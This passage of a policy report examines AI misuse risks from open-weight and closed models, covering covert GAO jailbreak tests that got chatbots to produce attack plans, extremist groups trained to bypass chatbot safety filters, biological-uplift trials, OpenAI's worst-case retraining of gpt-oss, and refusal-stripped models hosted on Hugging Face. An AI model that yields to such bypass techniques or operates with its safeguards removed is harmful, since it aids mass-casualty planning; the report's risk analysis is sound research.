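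The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, ran a test closer to what a determined attacker would do. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* reports that in spring 2026 GAO staff covertly asked ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok for help with attacks. All four services resisted, for example by refusing, deleting information or suspending accounts. The investigators got around this with common techniques, and each service produced a feasible plan in under 12 hours. Two plans were for bombings meant to kill many people, and two were for attacks on the electricity grid. None of the information was new, but GAO found that the chatbots had assembled in hours what might otherwise have taken weeks or months.

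Suspending an account did not stop GAO's investigators, who were patient and had a plan, but it might stop someone less persistent. The suspension also leaves a record that police can request.

### Attacks in which someone used a chatbot

Tech Against Terrorism also tracks real incidents. By July 2026 its tracker contained more than 30 public cases in which AI had acted as an "operational assistant" in terrorism, violent extremism or mass violence. The cases involved at least 11 AI tools and were linked to more than 70 deaths. The link is loose, because an attacker who consulted a chatbot might have killed as many people without it.

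The published totals do not separate open tools from closed ones. The best-known cases, however, mostly involve closed consumer chatbots:

| Case | AI tool | How the user reached it |
|---|---|---|
| Windsor Castle, December 2021 | Sarai, a companion chatbot | Closed, through a commercial app |
| Las Vegas, January 2025 | ChatGPT | Closed, through OpenAI's service |
| Florida State University, April 2025 (alleged) | ChatGPT | Closed, through OpenAI's service |
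| Boko Haram, Nigeria | ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok | Closed, through the companies' services |
| Boko Haram, Nigeria | Meta AI, DeepSeek | Chatbots built on open-weight models, apparently through the companies' services |

A US Army soldier shot himself in a rented Tesla Cybertruck outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas on New Year's Day, and the vehicle exploded, leaving seven people with minor injuries. Police said he had used ChatGPT in his preparations. OpenAI said the chatbot had given him information that was already public and had warned him against harmful or illegal acts. If that is right, a search engine would have served him nearly as well. The FBI said the case appeared to be a suicide, which also shows how broad these counts are.

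The Florida case may have larger consequences for AI companies. *OpenAI is under scrutiny after two mass shooters used ChatGPT* (Bond, 2026) reports that the state opened a criminal investigation into OpenAI in April 2026 over accusations that ChatGPT had advised the alleged gunman. If he had instead used an open-weight model with its safeguards removed on his own laptop, no company would have been running the service. The state could have investigated only the developer that published the original weights and perhaps an anonymous person who altered them.

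Broekaert and Webber (2025), in *AI Use in Terrorist Plots and Attacks Surges in 2025*, describe a sharp rise in such cases. Some increase was inevitable, because many more people now use chatbots and investigators have learned to look for the conversations. As with hacking, misuse of closed models is also more likely to be recorded than misuse of open ones. Police who know that a suspect had a ChatGPT account can ask OpenAI for the logs, but they might overlook a model on a seized computer, or find that its owner had deleted the conversations.

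### Boko Haram's AI teams

The most detailed evidence about an organised group comes from Antonia Juelich, a researcher at Cambridge University. In summer 2025 and early 2026 she interviewed former members of Boko Haram, the jihadist movement in north-eastern Nigeria. They told her they had begun using AI years earlier (Juelich, 2026, *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up*).

The study covered in The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning* draws on 57 interviews with 27 people. The Islamic State has reportedly offered training since 2023 in writing prompts and bypassing safety filters, and it trained Boko Haram commanders. Chow (2026), in *Boko Haram exploited US and Chinese AI chatbots for attacks*, reports that the foreign trainers used laptops with encryption software and VPNs. Both of Boko Haram's factions set up AI teams, which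 had five to 20 people according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals. The teams asked chatbots questions and passed on the answers for use in daily operations, including planning attacks, maintaining weapons and making bombs.

It is hard to tell how much this helped. Former fighters said it had helped them attack with smaller units and lose fewer of their own, but over the long war the group was also gaining experience and getting advice from the Islamic State. The interviews ended in early 2026, so the models the fighters described were weaker than today's, and companies may have changed the safeguards since.

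Account bans are a poor defence against a group like this, because a member who loses an account can open another and try a method that worked for a colleague. HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks* quotes Juelich calling for tests against trained groups whose members share methods and return after switching accounts.

Downloaded weights would still give such a group two advantages. No company could read its questions, and a small model on a laptop would work without an internet connection. Offline use could help around Lake Chad, where Boko Haram fights, since only about 13 per cent of people in neighbouring Chad were online in 2025. But the teams seem to have managed well enough with popular chatbots, and nothing in the published accounts indicates that they ran models themselves.

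### People radicalised alone

For a person who becomes radicalised at home, without trainers or colleagues, a chatbot may matter more as company than as a source of technical knowledge. Jaswant Singh Chail, who went to Windsor Castle with a crossbow on Christmas Day 2021, had discussed his plan to kill Queen Elizabeth with Sarai, a chatbot he regarded as his girlfriend. Benchmarks that grade single answers don't measure this sort of influence, which can build up over weeks as a chatbot treats someone's grievances as serious and eases their doubts.

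The loss of a provider's records probably matters more for attacks planned by one person than for any other kind of terrorism. Police can infiltrate an organisation or intercept its messages, but someone planning an attack alone may confide only in a chatbot. The provider of a closed model could then be the only outsider able to raise the alarm, and nobody could do so if the person ran an open-weight model at home. Even with a closed model, the provider has to notice the threat and act on it. Chail's conversations with his chatbot, Sarai, did not prevent him from reaching the castle grounds, where police arrested him.

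### Whether extremists will adopt open models

Some terrorism scholars think that fears about AI are exaggerated. Terrorists have been quick to adopt new means of communication, from newspapers to livestreaming, but they usually attack with whatever is cheap, reliable and available. In 2009 President Obama warned that groups such as al-Qaeda wanted to launch cyberattacks. Years later, researchers still could not confidently attribute any destructive cyberattack to a terrorist organisation. Meanwhile, terrorists had been killing people with knives and vehicles. On this view, AI saves extremists time on translation, propaganda and research but does not give them new capabilities.

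People's limited attention constrains propaganda, as CopyCop's little-read websites also suggest. Followers of jihadist groups value the authority of religious scholars, so they may not accept doctrine written by a machine. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* predicts that the overall effect will be "cumulative rather than revolutionary". Broekaert and Clarke, who study jihadist movements, reject talk of pandemonium but point out that al-Qaeda and the Islamic State are very decentralised and have many followers who act on their own, so tools that make planning easier are especially useful to these groups.

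Tech Against Terrorism stresses that terrorists do not have to build anything. They can remove the safeguards from an open-weight model and run it offline, where nobody can monitor them. The sceptics' reasoning then seems to support the opposite conclusion, because a free program that answers every question and needs no account is the sort of cheap, simple tool they say terrorists like.

Small open-weight models with their refusals removed are free and run on a gaming computer, so money is not much of an obstacle to using them. But removing the refusals can make a model less accurate, the best open-weight models need expensive hardware, and an attacker may be unable to recognise a wrong answer. Using a chatbot on a phone is also easier than running a model locally. If terrorists prefer what is familiar and convenient, most of them probably use ChatGPT, and the known cases fit that.

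For now, open-weight models probably add little to what terrorists can get from closed ones, mainly because closed models already provide so much help. That could change if closed providers make their chatbots harder to misuse. Impulsive people might give up after a few refusals, but trained groups such as Boko Haram's AI teams would have a good reason to switch to an open model with its safeguards removed. Better safeguards on closed models would still be worthwhile, but they would make open models a more important alternative.

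There is still little evidence of what extremists have gained from AI. In March 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) asked GAO to examine what is known about how AI has changed their ability to conduct terrorist activities. The covert tests show only what a capable investigator can get from a chatbot. A count of plots that failed or succeeded because of an AI model's advice would be much more informative, but investigators can rarely tell what an attacker would have done without that advice.

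### A pre-mortem on the first major attack

*A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (Casper, Kamachee, Weinstock and colleagues, including Juelich, 2026) examines how mistakes by developers, distributors and governments could contribute to an AI-enabled terrorist attack by cyber, biological or chemical means. In a pre-mortem, people imagine that something has gone badly wrong and work out how it happened. The paper, which Harvard's Belfer Center published on 15 October, ends with nine falsifiable predictions.

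In *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?*, Pazzanese (2026) interviewed Stephen Casper about the paper. Casper counts an attack as major if it kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does over $1 billion of damage. The incidents in Tech Against Terrorism's tracker average a little over two deaths each, so the paper is about attacks far worse than the usual case. Casper expects the model used in such an attack to be either a closed frontier model with poor safeguards or an open-weight model.

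This prediction rules out very little. It would be wrong if the attackers had used a well-protected closed model, but after an attack that killed 50 people, hardly anyone would call the model well protected. The prediction also doesn't specify which of the two routes is likelier. On the evidence so far, a closed chatbot seems likelier for an attack with ordinary weapons, but the pre-mortem doesn't cover such attacks. The answer may differ for the attacks it does cover. Hackers already use open-weight models to break into companies, and someone trying to make a biological or chemical weapon would need help over a long period, which gives a closed model's provider more opportunities to notice.

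## Biological weapons: testing how far open models can be pushed

No one is known to have used an AI model to carry out a biological attack, but the possibility still dominates the debate about publishing powerful models. According to Zhang, nearly all of developers' published safety policies set limits on how much a model can help with weapons of mass destruction and with hacking, and promise extra precautions if a model exceeds them.

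One reason is that a contagious disease could kill millions of people. Another is that very few people have been both willing and able to attempt a biological attack. Aum Shinrikyo, the sect that made sarin, also worked on biological weapons and failed, although it had money, premises and trained scientists. If an open-weight model turned out to supply what such a group lacked, nobody could withdraw the model after the first attack.

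When an attack could do this much damage, even a tiny change in its probability matters. Suppose, with invented numbers, that publishing a model raises the yearly chance of an attack that kills ten million people by one in 100,000. That would mean an average of 100 more deaths a year. No experiment could detect such a small change in probability, so researchers measure what they can observe, such as how well a model answers biology questions or whether it helps beginners in a laboratory.

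### From intent to attack

OpenAI's tests divide a biological attack into five stages: forming a plan, acquiring the agent, producing more of it, preparing it for use and releasing it. Each stage requires some mix of written knowledge, laboratory skill and materials.

Language models can most obviously supply written knowledge. Laboratory skill is harder to get from text because much of it is tacit knowledge, such as how to judge by eye whether cells are healthy, which people normally learn by practising. No model can supply materials or equipment, so some defences work equally well against users of open and closed models. One is worldwide screening of orders for synthetic DNA, which Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) include in their international list of priorities for AI safety research.

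Help with one stage is of little use to someone who will fail at the next. A novice with a one-in-ten chance of getting through each of four stages would have a one-in-10,000 chance of getting through them all. A model that guaranteed success at one stage would raise this to one in 1,000. The risk would be ten times higher, but the novice would still almost certainly fail. This is why a model's score on a biology test, which mostly reflects written knowledge, is not a direct measure of the risk of an attack.

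### The most dangerous gpt-oss that OpenAI could make

Developers had often judged the safety of an open-weight model by how often the released version refused harmful requests, which is a poor guide when anyone can change the model. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes a different test that OpenAI ran before it released gpt-oss in August 2025. OpenAI tried to build the most dangerous version of the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, that a well-resourced attacker could make.

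The imagined attacker has technical experts, good training software, specialist data and at least $1 million to spend on computing. They can retrain an existing model extensively but cannot build an equally good one from scratch. This attacker is much more capable than the novice who might eventually download the retrained model.

The researchers first trained the model until it almost never refused requests, with no loss of general ability. Then they trained it further on biology, with access to a web browser. Most of the improvement came from removing the refusals and adding the browser, not from the specialist biology data, so an attacker with a far smaller budget could probably have gotten much of the same benefit.

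They compared this version with OpenAI's closed model o3, also without its refusals, and with the best open-weight models of the time:

| Test | Compared with o3 | Compared with other open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Tacit knowledge, multiple choice | One point better | About equal to Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in laboratory procedures | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1 |
| Long answers on the five stages | Worse | No clear difference |
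| Solving problems with unpublished procedures | Worse | Better |
| Four tests by the non-profit SecureBio | About equal | 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 |

OpenAI's safety policy rates a model "High" in biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below that threshold. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group concluded that even the retrained gpt-oss did not reach it. The company also examined whether the release would increase the biological capabilities available in open-weight models, and found that on most tests another open model already scored at or near the same level. Wallace and colleagues accepted that gpt-oss might add a small amount of new biological capability, and OpenAI released the model.

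When OpenAI compared gpt-oss with other open models, it probably overestimated how much danger gpt-oss added, because it did not retrain its rivals' models in the same way and so underestimated how dangerous they could become. The comparison with o3 is less reassuring, because o3 was not the most worrying closed model. In July 2025, a month before gpt-oss's release, OpenAI had decided to treat ChatGPT Agent as having High capability in biology.

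Wallace and colleagues also list reasons why a real attacker might do better. Their biology data was limited, their software for running the model was simple, and an attacker could give the model some of the documents that OpenAI had filtered out of its training data. Most of the tests used harmless questions as substitutes for dangerous ones. The retrained model beat the expert baseline on the long written answers but fell well short of experts at finding errors in procedures, which may be closer to what a struggling beginner needs.

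OpenAI wanted to release the model, so it had an interest in a reassuring answer, though SecureBio's involvement provides some outside evidence. The study is still a much more serious attempt to anticipate misuse than counting refusals, but it cannot establish that a model is harmless. Zhang quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told Canada's House of Commons in 2026 that existing tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe.

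### Open models released since gpt-oss

The 2025 scores are now out of date, but gpt-oss has since served as a point of comparison for a newer model. Meta tested its Code World Model, an open-weight model for programming, against gpt-oss-120b and two other open models. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) found that it did no better than the other three in biology and chemistry, and concluded that releasing it was unlikely to increase catastrophic risk. OpenAI had justified gpt-oss partly by pointing to earlier open models, so this is an example of the moving baseline.

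The American company Reflection AI used the same kind of comparison in November 2026. Its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) rates Beam, an open-weight model with 501 billion parameters, as "Limited" for biological weapons. This means that Beam does not materially increase the danger relative to comparable open-weight models. Beam could receive this rating even if all of these models, including Beam, were dangerous.

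Some developers do not test for biological weapons risks. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) describes weapons tests on a family of medium-sized open models, including copies with their refusals removed. The developers assumed an attacker working at home and excluded biological weapons because making them requires specialised equipment. They also did not consider such tests a priority for a model of this size. Their decision is reasonable if the need for equipment and skill will keep stopping amateurs whatever they read, but that is disputed.

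Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues estimate that open-weight models are three to 12 months behind the best closed ones. If the same gap applied to biology, the best open models would have matched ChatGPT Agent by about July 2026 at the latest, shortly before GLM-5.3 came out. It may not apply, because open models could be unexpectedly weak at biology, as Kimi K3 was at writing exploits. Still, it would be unwise to assume that Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 or DeepSeek V4 are as limited as the models OpenAI tested in 2025. The same group reports that AI models now beat experts with PhDs on some tests relevant to biological and chemical misuse, and that people can consistently get around the models' safeguards.

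### Removing the knowledge before training

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether the effects of filtering a model's training data can withstand a determined attacker. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch, one on the full collection of text and the others on versions that left out potentially dangerous biology.

The filter first flagged every document that contained at least two terms from a list of technical terms. The strictest version removed all the flagged documents, between 8 and 9 per cent of the total. A less strict version used a second program to check the flagged documents in the final phase of training and keep the harmless ones. Filtering used less than 1 per cent as much computing power as training.

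The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on tests of general knowledge and common sense, but no better than guessing on the harder of the two tests of risky biology. To simulate an attack, the researchers then retrained the models on the sort of text they had removed. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 training steps on about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as much as models protected by earlier methods, which developers apply after the main training. Retraining on ordinary encyclopedia articles quickly undid one of those earlier methods, but it did not restore the filtered models' missing knowledge of biology.

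This is impressive compared with refusals, but it is still not much of an obstacle. The retraining took about 17 hours on two data-centre GPUs, which would cost around $100 to rent. An attacker who could do that could easily pay for more. O'Brien and colleagues think the harder part would be finding good text to train on. The harmless substitute they used came from a project whose data and tests had cost more than $200,000 to produce.

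Filtering also fails when the attacker supplies the information. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers, and the filtered models did well when they could read the relevant summary before answering. Adding one of the earlier methods made the models worse at using such text, but no combination of defences stopped an attacker who both retrained the model and gave it the documents. O'Brien and colleagues reply that people who can find the right document can read it themselves. That is true of experts, but a novice may need a model to explain the document.

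OpenAI had also filtered the training data for gpt-oss, with little apparent effect. It reused an existing filter for weapons-related material and roughly halved the text from several biology collections. In biology, gpt-oss still did about as well as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability for which OpenAI had not made that reduction. This conflicts less than it seems to with the result from O'Brien and colleagues, because a model can still learn a subject from half as much text, and they removed far more. But their models were small and weak by 2025 standards, and their multiple-choice questions tested factual recall. A much larger model might infer some of the missing knowledge from the harmless biology that remains.

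The method has drawbacks that general tests do not measure. A filter this strict removes much legitimate science, so the resulting model may be less useful to a vaccine researcher. A closed provider can reduce this problem by keeping the dangerous documents in a separate database that its model can access only when serving trusted customers, but the developer of an open-weight model has to make one choice for all users.

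Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues call careful filtering of training data the safeguard currently hardest to remove from a released model. Developers have been slow to adopt it fully. More than a year after *Deep Ignorance* was published, Reflection AI removed duplicates, sexual content and personal data from Beam's training text, but postponed filters aimed at particular harms.

### Models that design biological molecules

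Scientists also use AI models trained on proteins or DNA to predict a protein's shape or propose a new molecule. Many of these models are free to download. *BioTIER* (2026), which introduces a test of how reliably language models refuse dangerous biology requests, describes growing concern that biological models could help someone design a new pathogen.

For now, the concern is mainly about people with training, because someone still has to understand, make and test the design. Language models may lower this barrier by operating the tools for their users. *ABC-Bench* (2026) found that leading AI agents matched or beat human experts on tasks that combine biology with software.

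As a precaution, the developers of Evo 2, an open model trained on DNA from many forms of life, excluded viruses that infect humans and other complex organisms from its training data. Such safeguards may not last. Casper and colleagues cite research in which filtering data on narrow scientific topics gave no durable protection, and an excluded ability can partly return.

Other developers withhold the tool and publish only a description. AISI's *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026) describes a test, built with SecureBio, of whether AI agents can reconstruct a tool from limited public information. As agents get better at this, developers gain less by keeping weights private. A strong open-weight coding model could therefore weaken the protection around a closed biological model, even if it contained little biological knowledge.

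### Trials with novices

The most direct way to measure uplift is to give some people an AI model, give others only the internet, and compare how they do. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists the main studies so far, including these:

| Year | Participants | Task | Result with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 15 teams | Planning exercise in biology | No significant difference |
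| 2024 | 30 experts | Several kinds of weapon | No significant difference |
| 2025 | 8 people | Laboratory work | No evidence of help |
| 2025 | 10 people | Laboratory work | Looked better, but too few people to tell |
| 2026 | 57 novices | Biology problems on a computer | 4.16 times as accurate |
| 2026 | 153 novices | Laboratory work | No significant difference in completing the main tasks |

The largest of these is a randomised trial run by Active Site, a research organisation in Cambridge, Massachusetts. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports that it lasted eight weeks in the summer of 2025, with 39 four-hour sessions. The volunteers, mostly undergraduates, had little or no laboratory experience. They used a harmless virus to attempt tasks that together resemble making a virus from a known genetic sequence. Staff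 gave them safety training and a goal for each task but no instructions, so they had to work out for themselves which materials to use.

Seventy-seven volunteers could use the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI without the usual filters for dangerous requests. The other 76 had only the internet. Four people in the AI group completed the three central tasks, compared with five in the internet group.

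The AI group did better in some smaller ways. About 69 per cent grew cells successfully, compared with 55 per cent of the others, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. They also got further through the procedures, and were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Combining all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean AI made success less likely, to 2.62.

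The trial's designers had expected about 19 per cent of the internet group and 40 per cent of the AI group to finish the central tasks, but only 5 to 7 per cent of each group did. With so few successes, a trial of this size would miss a true doubling of the odds almost two times out of three. The result makes a large effect from mid-2025 models unlikely but doesn't rule out a moderate one.

Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, which fits the idea that people learn laboratory work by watching it. Volunteers who used AI more heavily did no better at growing cells. During the study, the AI group became less convinced that the models were helping, while the internet group became more convinced that AI would have helped them.

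*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found a very different result for tasks done on a computer. Its 57 novices worked on eight sets of difficult biology problems, for up to 13 hours on the longest. Those with AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without. The researchers had scores from experts working without AI for four of the sets, and the novices with AI beat the experts on three of them, although the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. The models alone often did better than the novices using them, so the novices were not getting the most out of the models.

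These models had their ordinary safeguards, yet almost 90 per cent of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information. That weakens the argument that closed models protected this knowledge in 2025. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models that year, after their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices make biological weapons.

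### Whether inexperience will keep protecting people

The simplest reading of the two 2026 studies is that AI helps people much more with answering questions than with hands-on laboratory work. Hong and colleagues infer that written tests may overstate how much a model helps a novice in a laboratory, though they also say their result is not an estimate of the worst case. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, likewise finds mixed evidence, with more help for digital analysis than for physical work.

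Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, challenge part of this reading. Their team, from SecureBio and the research organisation RAND, reviewed the Active Site volunteers' chats and laboratory notebooks. One task was to choose pieces of DNA and join them in the laboratory. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having asked for the right pieces. Only 12 of them finished the task, which suggested that poor laboratory technique was the problem. But many of the 56 had also asked for wrong pieces and then used them. Only 29 people had both the right pieces and a suitable method in their last attempt, so the success rate at the practical step could have been as high as 41 per cent instead of 21.

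The models had often given bad advice about that choice, which needs no manual skill. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the same mistakes and handle badly written questions better. The researchers expect that a new trial could find a larger effect. The 41 per cent may overstate the novices' ability, because those who chose correctly were perhaps already more able. Better advice might also have allowed less careful people to reach the practical step and fail there. Even so, the reanalysis is a good reason not to assume that the 2025 result will always hold for laboratory work.

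Other SecureBio scientists go further in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) draw on about 60 years of combined laboratory experience to argue that the simplest route to misuse requires only basic skills, so inexperience is a weak defence. Their argument gets some support from the cell-growing task, which more than half of the internet group completed without a teacher, but much less from the central sequence as a whole, which more than nine in ten volunteers in each group failed to complete. The volunteers also had a fully equipped laboratory and a stock of materials, which an attacker would have to obtain without attracting attention.

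Machines may eventually do some of the practical work. *ABC-Bench* reports an experiment in which an OpenAI model wrote and ran the instructions for a laboratory robot that successfully assembled DNA. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) describes a more ambitious system at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, where AI agents turn a request in plain language into an experiment and operate the instruments. But people built that laboratory, prepared its chemicals and dealt with some of the breakdowns. The system worked only with DNA and related molecules, not living cells, and nobody has tested whether it would help a novice do something dangerous.

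Although the Active Site trial used only closed models, its results may now apply better to open ones. The companies' filters were off, as they would be for someone running an open model with its safeguards removed, and the best open-weight models of late 2026 are probably at least as capable as the closed models of mid-2025. If so, the trial is fairly good evidence that an open model does not yet turn most beginners into competent virologists. It is much weaker evidence about the graduate student in Zhang's taxonomy, who already has hands-on skill and needs help with planning.

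Slow tr results are a bigger problem for open models than for closed ones. If a new trial found that a closed model gave novices substantial help, its provider could tighten the filters the same week. Hong and colleagues published their results six months after the last session, long enough for open-weight models to close much or all of the gap with the models their volunteers had used. The developer of an open-weight model who wants this kind of evidence has to run the trial and wait for the results before publishing the weights.

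## Withdrawing a model: an order to Anthropic and takedowns at Hugging Face

In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off access to its two most advanced models, both closed. Within hours nobody could use them, though only for a time. In October, Hugging Face removed an altered copy of the open-weight model GLM-5.3 from its site, but this only made that version slightly harder to find, and other altered copies stayed online.

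### Nineteen days without Fable 5

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which shared the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was meant for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a few trusted partners for defensive security work. Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, then found a way to make Fable 5 identify software flaws despite its safeguards. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw.

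At 5:21 pm Washington time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. The letter ordered the company to stop all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and those on Anthropic's staff, from using either model. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, says this took a matter of hours. Amazon's cloud division announced the same evening that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access for "all users in all regions", according to LBC (2026).

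Commerce was able to move so fast probably because it used a type of letter that imposes an export licence requirement immediately, without public consultation. It had used such letters before to block sales of advanced chips to China.

On 26 June the department let a list of American companies and agencies use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored general access the next day.

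Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says Fable 5 was "deployed to hundreds of millions of people". This presumably counts everyone who could have used it, since it had been out for only three days. Customers still had Anthropic's older models, so most of them lost only some quality and convenience. Security staff lost more. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) notes that the ban covered cyber defenders from partner countries, who were among Mythos 5's intended users.

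Some of the harm continued after the order ended. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99 per cent of the time, but acknowledges in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the filter also flags harmless requests more often during ordinary coding. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) suggests that the order also gave foreign customers a reason not to build on American AI.

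People disagree about whether the order was justified. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, said the bypass made a "cyber weapon" usable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the technique exposed only routine defensive work, and that every other model it tested, including the open-weight Kimi K2.7, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic had reason to play down the problem, but if it is right, the government spent almost three weeks blocking something people could have got from a free download. The government might still have been right to worry, because one successful bypass can lead to a broader one, and the model behind Fable 5 could do far more than Kimi K2.7.

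Officials may also have had other motives. The Council on Foreign Relations reports that some people attribute the order to Anthropic's sharing of a powerful version with a South Korean telecommunications company, while others see it as part of Anthropic's quarrel with the Pentagon. The episode is good evidence that a government can get a closed model withdrawn quickly, but there is no public evidence that the withdrawal prevented an attack.

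### One removal among thousands of models

In July 2026, Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models tagged as having had their safeguards removed, according to Stokel-Walker (2026) in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Transformer, 11 November). Many were still there when he wrote the article. The July count is a rough guide at best, because a tag doesn't show how capable a model is or how well the removal worked.

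Hugging Face's content policy bans models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. A stripped model does not necessarily break this rule, since its maker may only have wanted it to stop refusing. The GLM-5.3 variant that the site took down in early October was an easy case because its uploader had advertised it for attacks in its name. The same uploader still offered another stripped copy of GLM-5.3, which refused 7.5 per cent of harmful requests in the uploader's own tests. Users must accept conditions to download it.

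Other models that seem to break the policy as written also stayed up. One uploader describes a version of GLM-5.3 as built for offensive security and claims that it produced working ransomware in tests. Uploaders may exaggerate to attract downloads, but Stokel-Walker notes that GLM-5.3 complied with every harmful request in one set of Anthropic's tests once its restrictions were removed. Hugging Face did not answer when he asked why it had removed one such model and not others.

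Alan Woodward, a security expert at the University of Surrey, calls the collection "a natural magnet for the bad guys". He accepts that determined criminals could strip a model themselves, but thinks offering finished copies to everyone is a different matter. George Kurtz, who runs the security company CrowdStrike, told Transformer that such models were "certainly problematic".

The developer of one program for removing refusals says that it merely turns a model into "an answering machine". He also claims that most of the demand comes from legitimate research, according to *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現* (何, 2026), a summary of the Transformer article. Woodward agrees that security professionals can use unrestricted models to investigate flaws. This is plausible, given that closed models refused to help Hugging Face investigate the attack on its own systems in July. But nobody has measured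 what share of downloads goes to people doing such work, and it can't be worked out from a download count.

Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics and games technology, doubts that the benefits outweigh the risks. Andrew Arditi, whose 2024 research explained how a small part of a model's internals controls refusal, says he feels "a bit torn". He would like researchers to look for ways to customise a model without removing nearly all its limits. A security company could then get help with malware from a model that still refuses to give advice on explosives, but criminals could still choose the version with no limits.

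The variant that Hugging Face removed had been available for at most about five weeks, because Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3 only at the end of August. Anyone who downloaded it in that time still has it, and others can download the original and strip its safeguards again, or use one of the versions that remain.

### Where control is still possible

Several kinds of company can still get in the way of someone misusing an open-weight model, and the police can act against the person. Each of these controls works on some actors and fails on others:

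| Control | Mainly stops | Does not stop |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing sites | Lone novices looking for a finished stripped copy | Groups with a member who can strip a model; anyone who already has a copy |
| Inference providers | Criminal groups without their own hardware | States; people running small models at home |
| Cloud companies | Criminal groups that rent GPUs for large models | States with data centres; hijackers of other people's servers; novices with a gaming computer |
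| Payment services | Sellers of criminal tools who take cards | Sellers who take cryptocurrency; people who share models free |
| Prosecution | People who fear the police and live within their reach | State hackers; criminals whose own government protects them; attackers who expect to die |

Sharing sites could police harmful models much better than they do now. Uploaders can easily evade checks based on a model's name by choosing a less obvious one. A site could instead test each popular model with a standard set of harmful requests and require proof of identity from anyone who wants to download one that answers nearly all of them. Researchers could still get the model, and the site would know who had it. Testing very large models costs money, but Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face should make this more affordable. The main limit is that users can move banned models to other sites. When Civitai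 banned models of real people, users moved thousands of them to Hugging Face within about two months.

Inference providers are probably the most useful place to act against hacking with the largest models, since the hacker who broke into more than 100 companies was presumably using one. But most providers have shown little sign of looking for misuse. Epoch AI used some of them to write exploits for Firefox, and none intervened. Even if the big providers improved, a criminal would need only one careless competitor, perhaps in another country. Monitoring by providers would also do little against fraud, where most requests look innocent.

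A company that rents out data-centre GPUs could check the identity of anyone who wants enough of them to run a model like GLM-5.3. This would inconvenience few ordinary customers. A gang could evade the check with a false identity or a front company, but that takes effort and leaves evidence.

Payment companies can put a lot of pressure on businesses that depend on them, and their pressure made Civitai change its rules. They don't have this power over Haotian AI, the face-swapping program, whose customers pay in cryptocurrency, or over the many people who give away models stripped of their safeguards.

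Prosecution doesn't require any AI company's cooperation, but it usually comes after the harm and depends on finding the offender. It probably deters a teenager who makes fake nudes of classmates more than it deters the operators of a scam compound. The threat of prison means little to someone planning a suicide attack, although police who learn of the plan can still arrest them.

Even together, these controls don't stop states from running whatever models they like, or individuals from running small models on home computers. States could do a great deal of harm without open-weight models. The gap for individuals will matter more as small models improve.

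### What the law says about publishing weights

The European Union's AI Act exempts developers of free and open-source general-purpose models from some paperwork, such as technical documentation for regulators and for companies that build on the model. To qualify, a developer must publish the weights under a licence that lets people use, change and share them, and must also publish information about the model's design and use. Exempt developers must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data.

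The exemption does not apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer of such a model has to test it, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents, whether or not the weights are public. Covenant-72B, which volunteers trained over the internet, took about a twentieth of that many operations. Kimi K3 uses 104 billion parameters for each token, so by the usual rule of thumb it would pass the threshold if Moonshot trained it on more than about 16 trillion tokens, which is not unusual for a large model.

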